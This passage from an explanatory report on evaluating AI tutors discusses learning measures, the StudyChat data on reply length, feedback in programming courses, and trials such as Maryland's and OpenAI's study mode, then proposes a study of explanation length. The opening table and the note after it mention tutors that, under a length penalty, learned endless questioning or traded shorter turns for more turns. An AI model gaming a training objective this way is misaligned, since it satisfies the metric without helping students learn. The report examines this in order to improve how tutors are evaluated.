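| **Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues** | Later success without giving away the answer | A simulated student and LLM judges | Depends heavily on the penalty and the simulated student | Not in the main results |
| **Chang and colleagues** | Eight aspects of a whole conversation | A reward model and simulated students | Endless questioning without a turn penalty | 5.3 → 6.9 rounds, but no word counts |

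A developer who trains a tutor should record words per turn and turns per conversation, because a tutor can reduce one by increasing the other. The test conversations should include students who remain stuck after two hints, since a tutor that has learned only to withhold answers will not help them. If teachers do not prefer the tuned tutor to a strong model with a good prompt, the prompted model is the better choice.

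## Testing whether learners understood

Teachers who prefer one tutor to another are predicting that students will learn more from it. To check this, the developer has to give students the explanations and see what they can do afterwards. The quickest measures come from the chat itself, and the most convincing one takes a week or more.

| Measure | For the student who wrote 4/12 | What it can miss |
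|---|---|---|
| **Next turn** | Replies "Oh, I see" | The student may be polite, may have given up, or may now be sure of a new wrong idea |
| **Next answer** | Answers A's closing question with 7/8 | Whether the student could have turned 3/4 into 6/8 alone |
| **Immediate unaided test** | Adds 1/2 + 1/8 with the chat closed | How much the student will soon forget |
| **Transfer to new problems** | Adds 1/4 + 2/3, where neither denominator is a multiple of the other | Progress on the kind of sum the tutor explained; forgetting, if the test comes straight away |
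| **Delayed unaided test** | A week later, adds 2/5 + 3/10 and says why the pieces must be the same size | What the student practised in between; students who are absent |

A measure can also favour one explanation for reasons unrelated to understanding. A student who types 7/8 after explanation B may only be copying, but one who types it after explanation A has at least added 6/8 and 1/8. The transfer problem could favour B, because 1/4 + 2/3 requires a common multiple of 4 and 3, and B's list of multiples shows how to find one. The developer should therefore choose test questions that fit the aim in the specification before comparing any explanations.

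Success on one measure often does not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Kinder and colleagues in which students rated adaptive feedback as more useful, but their decisions about a new scenario were no more accurate. They also describe a study by Zhou and colleagues in which almost all the benefits of AI feedback disappeared when students worked without it.

Forgetting can change which of two teaching methods scores higher. In *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning*, students who learned from a text kept about half of their immediate score after a week. Those who reread the text did worst of all the groups on the immediate test, but a week later they averaged 7.87, compared with 6.78 for students who summarised it. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, but a developer who used only the immediate test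 would not have seen that the order might change.

### Confused students in StudyChat

Some of the most direct evidence on response length in real tutoring conversations comes from students' next messages. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed StudyChat, a public dataset of 16,851 exchanges between undergraduates on an artificial intelligence course and a GPT-4o mini tutor. The students mostly wanted help with programming assignments.

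A language model labelled every message. It marked a student as confused if they repeated or rephrased a question or made the same error again. This gave 1,718 moments of confusion from 152 students, each followed by a tutor reply and another student message. The tutor's replies averaged 442 words.

In their next message, students appeared to understand 11.7% of the time and showed renewed confusion 25.8% of the time. More than 60% of messages showed neither. Sharmin and colleagues then estimated how each of three features of the tutor's reply related to these outcomes, holding the other two constant. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no relation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

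| Feature of the reply | Apparent understanding | Renewed confusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Each extra 100 words** | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.89) | 1.10 (1.03 to 1.19) |
| **An example, comparison or analogy** | 2.08 (1.23 to 3.51) | 0.52 (0.27 to 1.00) |
| **Encouragement or sympathy** | 1.03 (0.63 to 1.67) | 1.16 (0.81 to 1.68) |

Each extra 100 words in a reply was associated with 20% lower odds of apparent understanding, equivalent to a drop from an 11.7% chance to about 9.6%. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the replies in the shortest quarter and 6.1% of those in the longest.

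Replies with an example or analogy had about double the odds of being followed by apparent understanding. However, only 90 of the 1,718 replies contained one, and about 19 of those were followed by apparent understanding, so the true odds could be anywhere from modestly higher to more than three times as high.

#### Why longer replies may not be the cause

A harder problem usually takes more words to explain, and the student is also less likely to understand it after one reply. These invented figures show how that could produce a result like the one in StudyChat even if length made no difference:

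| | Understood after a short reply | Understood after a long reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy confusions** | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| **Hard confusions** | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| **All confusions** | 17 of 100 (17%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |

Short and long replies do equally well when the confusions are equally hard. Short replies look twice as good overall only because the tutor mostly gave them to students with easy confusions.

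Sharmin and colleagues accounted for the same student appearing several times but not for how hard each confusion was to resolve, and they say their results do not establish cause. The finding about examples has the same weakness, because the tutor may have used analogies mainly for puzzling concepts and long code listings mainly for broken programs, and one kind of problem may be easier to resolve.

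The measure of understanding is also weak. It counts students as having understood if they write "got it" or move to a new topic without sounding confused, which would include a student who gave up on one question and asked about the next. The analysis also leaves out 194 confused messages because the conversation ended there, and some of those students may have left because the last reply solved their problem.

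Two people checked 150 exchanges and agreed closely with the model's labels for confusion and understanding (kappa of 0.87 to 0.95). But they used the same definitions as the model, so their agreement does not show that students who changed the subject had learned anything.

StudyChat mainly compares long replies with very long ones, so it also provides little evidence about replies as short as explanation A. The standard deviation of reply length was 136 words, which puts A's 47 words almost three standard deviations below the average. Even explanation B, at about 250 words, is much shorter than most of the replies.

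### The next answer in a programming course

A programming course can offer a firmer measure, because software can check whether the student's next attempt works. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) studied AI feedback in an online web development course. Across about 4,400 incorrect first attempts that received feedback, students who received longer messages were less likely to get the next attempt right. They also took longer to resubmit and needed more attempts after the feedback.

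The analysis accounted for differences between students and between exercises, which removes part of the problem with StudyChat. But two students can make different mistakes on the same exercise, and the student who makes the worse one may get a longer message. Mihaylova and colleagues also say their comparisons do not identify the effect of the feedback.

Their records also show that a student's next answer may have little to do with reading the feedback. Among students with an incorrect first attempt, including those who received no AI feedback, about half of the next submissions came within a minute. A student who resubmits after 20 seconds has probably looked for a quick fix. The platform recorded attaching a message to the student's work, but not whether the student read it.

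Students may correct an answer on the next attempt and still struggle with a later task. Students who had received AI feedback in one part of the course were less likely to solve that part's final-project exercises, which came without direct feedback. The feedback may not have caused this, because weaker students make more mistakes and so receive more feedback. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a corrected answer as evidence of lasting learning.

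### Experiments that vary the explanation

Random assignment keeps differences in difficulty from biasing the comparison, because each version of the explanation goes to similar students with similar problems. Several experiments have randomly assigned explanations of different length or detail, but most measured something other than learning. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, measured readers' confidence in an answer.

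In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), participants saw part of a film review and predicted whether a model had classified it as positive or negative. When a system chose the most relevant 10% of the text, participants were right 61% of the time, slightly less often than with randomly chosen words (63%). Accuracy rose as the system showed more text and began to level off at about 40% of the review. So an explanation can be too short to follow, but predicting a model's output is a different task from learning a skill such as adding fractions.

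*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) measured how long people took to respond. Making an explanation longer added around 10 seconds, while introducing new concepts added around 20. If the same is true of students, B's idea of a lowest common multiple may take them more effort than its extra sentences. A study of length should therefore count new ideas as well as words.

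Experiments with students come closer to testing understanding. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming*, Bernstein, Patel and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 971 first-year students one of two sets of three explanations for a piece of code. One set contained three general summaries from the same prompt. The other contained one explanation each of what the code did, the concept behind it, and its goal. Both sets were three short paragraphs, so the experiment mainly tested variety rather than length.

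On open questions about the code, students who saw the varied explanations did about 8 percentage points better than the other group. On the first task, 47.9% of them answered correctly, compared with 40.2%. The difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.095). On multiple-choice questions, every group scored above 87%, which left little room for either set of explanations to do better. Tutor developers should try the test questions on a few students first, because questions that almost everyone gets right cannot distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

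*Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026) compared layered AI feedback with direct feedback. It concluded that direct feedback was more efficient for short-term performance, while layered feedback could help with motivation and independence. The study had no delayed test, so it does not show which kind led to better retention.

Kulhavy's 1985 feedback experiment did measure learning, but its more complex feedback also added new kinds of information, so length and content changed together. None of these experiments changed only the length of a tutor's explanation and then tested students a week later.

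### Trials of whole tutors

Larger trials compare students who have an AI tutor with students who have something else. These trials show how much a result can depend on the test, but developers cannot use them to decide how long an explanation should be.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. The ordinary chatbot improved their performance during practice but left them worse off on a later exam without AI, as Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) report in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*. The harm disappeared with a version that gave teacher-designed hints. A developer who measured only performance on the practice problems would have recorded a gain from the ordinary chatbot.

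An ordinary chatbot does not always cause such a loss. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an immediate unaided test and 0.21 higher a week later. Both groups spent about the same time studying, so extra time does not explain the gain.

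Students who had AI write their essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above students without AI. When they wrote another essay on their own a week later, they scored 0.14 below the same comparison group. Grading only the first essays would have been misleading, because these students would have looked especially successful. The figures are rough, since only about seven students used AI this way and they chose to do so.

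*Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, from the SCALE Initiative at Stanford, describes a trial by Google and the education company Eedi in which students got help with mathematics through live chat. LearnLM wrote the replies, and a human tutor reviewed them. SCALE describes this as one of two trials to find that AI in chat-based tutoring can improve results. Because a tutor reviewed the replies, the result does not show what LearnLM would achieve alone. In such trials, the developer should save the replies that students received, since a tutor may have changed the model's draft.

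#### Study mode and OpenAI's measurement suite

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. One group used ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode, in sessions of about 40 minutes.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics. This is a relative difference, so if the comparison group averaged 60 marks, the study-mode students would have averaged about 69. Their neuroscience scores were slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Some of those students had technical problems that cut into their study time.

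A developer would have been too confident after testing only microeconomics and might have abandoned the tutor after testing only neuroscience. Because the trial compared study mode with no AI, it cannot show whether stopping to ask questions, as study mode does, teaches better than ChatGPT's usual fuller answers. OpenAI was testing its own product and described the analysis as unfinished.

OpenAI concluded that a single exam is not enough to measure how students change over time. It has developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and the SCALE Initiative. The suite's classifiers search students' conversations for moments of learning, such as when a student corrects an error. Automatic graders then assess whether the student achieved their objective and whether the model taught well. Other graders track the same student over several months, looking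 for signs of persistence, planning and recall. Students also take established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking.

The conversation measures could have the same weakness as the labels in StudyChat, because a student can sound persistent or satisfied without having learned the material. The suite can also include exam scores and classroom observations, which would let researchers check whether a rise in the conversation scores predicts better results when students work without AI. As of March 2026, a validation study with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 was under way.

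#### The Maryland trial and its critics

The University of Maryland tested its own assistant, based on GPT-4o, in courses with 2,379 undergraduates. It randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add the assistant to their course pages. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

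In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that the results are hard to believe because hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15% of students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those used it for just one session. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. The others had left or returned it to the default, which gave answers directly.

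A simple calculation supports this criticism. Liu and colleagues' smallest estimate of the fall in grades is 0.27 standard deviations. If using the assistant caused all of that, and only 15% of students used it, users' grades would have had to fall by 0.27/0.15, or 1.8 standard deviations, on average. That would take an average student to about the 4th percentile. Having the assistant on the course page might have changed how instructors taught or how students otherwise behaved, but that explanation would need evidence from the trial.

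The number of instructors also matters. The university assigned whole classes, so one instructor who marked strictly or set fewer quizzes could affect about 80 students. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, 2,379 students in 30 groups would give about as much information as 270 students assigned individually. Comparing sections of the same course reduces this problem but does not remove it.

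*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and a co-author of the study, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." Students in both groups could use other AI tools, so the trial tested the effect of having one more assistant. It provides weak evidence that AI explanations harm learning and none about how long they should be.

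The fairest comparison between versions of a tutor includes every student who was offered each version, whether or not they used it. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle-school students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the tutor less, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

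None of these trials isolates the effect of explanation length. A student with a tutor instead of a search engine gets different questions, hints and examples, as well as a different number of words. If the tutor helps, any of those differences could be the reason.

### A study of length and examples

The missing study would give students short or long explanations, with or without a concrete example, and test the students a week later without help. It would have to vary length and examples separately, because adding an example normally makes an explanation longer.

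For the fraction problem, every version could contain the 56-word form of explanation A. Half of the students would also see the 24-word example from earlier, which adds 2/3 and 1/6. The other half would see a general statement of the same length:

> Pieces have to be the same size before you can count them together, so you rewrite one or both fractions to make the denominators equal.

The long versions would add the same 170 words to each:

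| | General statement | Concrete example |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | 56 + 24 = 80 words | 56 + 24 = 80 words |
| **Long** | 56 + 24 + 170 = 250 words | 56 + 24 + 170 = 250 words |

The added words should resemble what the assistant would write, such as the list of multiples and the advice to estimate first. They must not include another example or the answer 7/8, or the long versions would differ in more than length. Every version should end with A's closing question.

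Building the long versions by adding sentences also keeps the wording of the shared part the same. A model told or trained to be brief may change its style as well as its length. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tuned a model with a length penalty in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, and it learned to use more compressed constructions, even where people would usually write something fuller. Students who struggled with such replies might be struggling with the style, so a developer who tests a tuned tutor's own short replies should first have teachers check that the replies are easy to read.

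#### Running the study

A short test beforehand would identify students who add the denominators, and a computer would randomly assign each of them to one of the four versions. The main result would be students' scores on the delayed test, where they add fractions such as 2/5 and 3/10 and explain why the pieces must be the same size. Teachers should mark the explanations without knowing which version each student saw. Students should take the test on paper or in a room without AI.

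An immediate test would show whether any difference fades, but taking it also gives students practice. The developer could give it to a random half of each group to see whether it affects the delayed scores.

The program should record how long each explanation stays on the screen. At 240 words a minute, the short versions take about 20 seconds to read and the long ones about a minute. A student who closes a long explanation after 10 seconds has not read it. FutureEd's *From the Field* also notes that students can skim a step-by-step solution without working out what went wrong.

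Scores can also rise because students spend more time studying. AEI describes a trial in which a tutor chose practice problems to suit each student. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without devices, almost entirely because they spent more time and effort practicing. If students given long explanations scored higher, the developer would want to know whether the words themselves helped or the students just spent more time thinking about fractions.

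The main comparison should still include every student, even those who hardly read the explanation. Removing students who closed the long explanation early would leave a more patient group to compare with all the students who saw the short one. It would also hide one of the main ways a long explanation can fail, which is that students don't finish it.

#### How many learners it needs

The number of learners on each side of a comparison depends on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect:

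$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a difference of 0.2, which would move an average student to about the 58th percentile, the calculation is

$$n=\frac{2\times 7.85}{0.04}\approx 393$$

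The study therefore needs about 393 learners with short explanations and 393 with long ones. The developer can use the same learners to test the effect of an example, because each learner counts in both comparisons. With 197 learners in each of the four groups, or 788 in all, the developer can compare 394 who get short explanations with 394 who get long ones, and 394 who get an example with 394 who don't.

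| Smallest difference to detect | Learners on each side |
|---|---|
| **0.4 standard deviations** | 99 |
| **0.2 standard deviations** | 393 |
| **0.1 standard deviations** | 1,570 |

Fischer and colleagues ran an experiment with fewer students. They compared students who could use an AI tutor throughout a study session with students who had to read alone first. The first group did 0.21 standard deviations better, but with 102 and 120 students in the groups, the difference fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.066), even with the benefit of adjusting for an earlier test. A similar adjustment could reduce the 393, but probably not by much, because the proposed study would admit only students who make the same mistake and so start with similar scores.

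A difference of 0.2 may also be optimistic. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, most of which changed far more than the length of an explanation. The effect of a single reply about fractions might be too small to detect. The developer could give each student the same style of explanation for several mistakes over a few weeks, which would also test whether the result holds beyond one sum.

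Testing whether an example helps more in a short explanation than in a long one requires a much larger study. To detect a difference of 0.2 between those two benefits, the developer would need 785 students in each of four groups, or 3,140 in all. A study of any size also needs extra students to allow for absences. If one student in five misses the delayed test, the developer has to start with 985 students to finish with 788.

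If the short and long groups had the same average score, with about 393 students in each, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.14 to 0.14 standard deviations, so the long explanations could still be slightly better. But each long explanation would take students about 40 seconds more to read, so the developer would have a good reason to keep the short ones for students like these.
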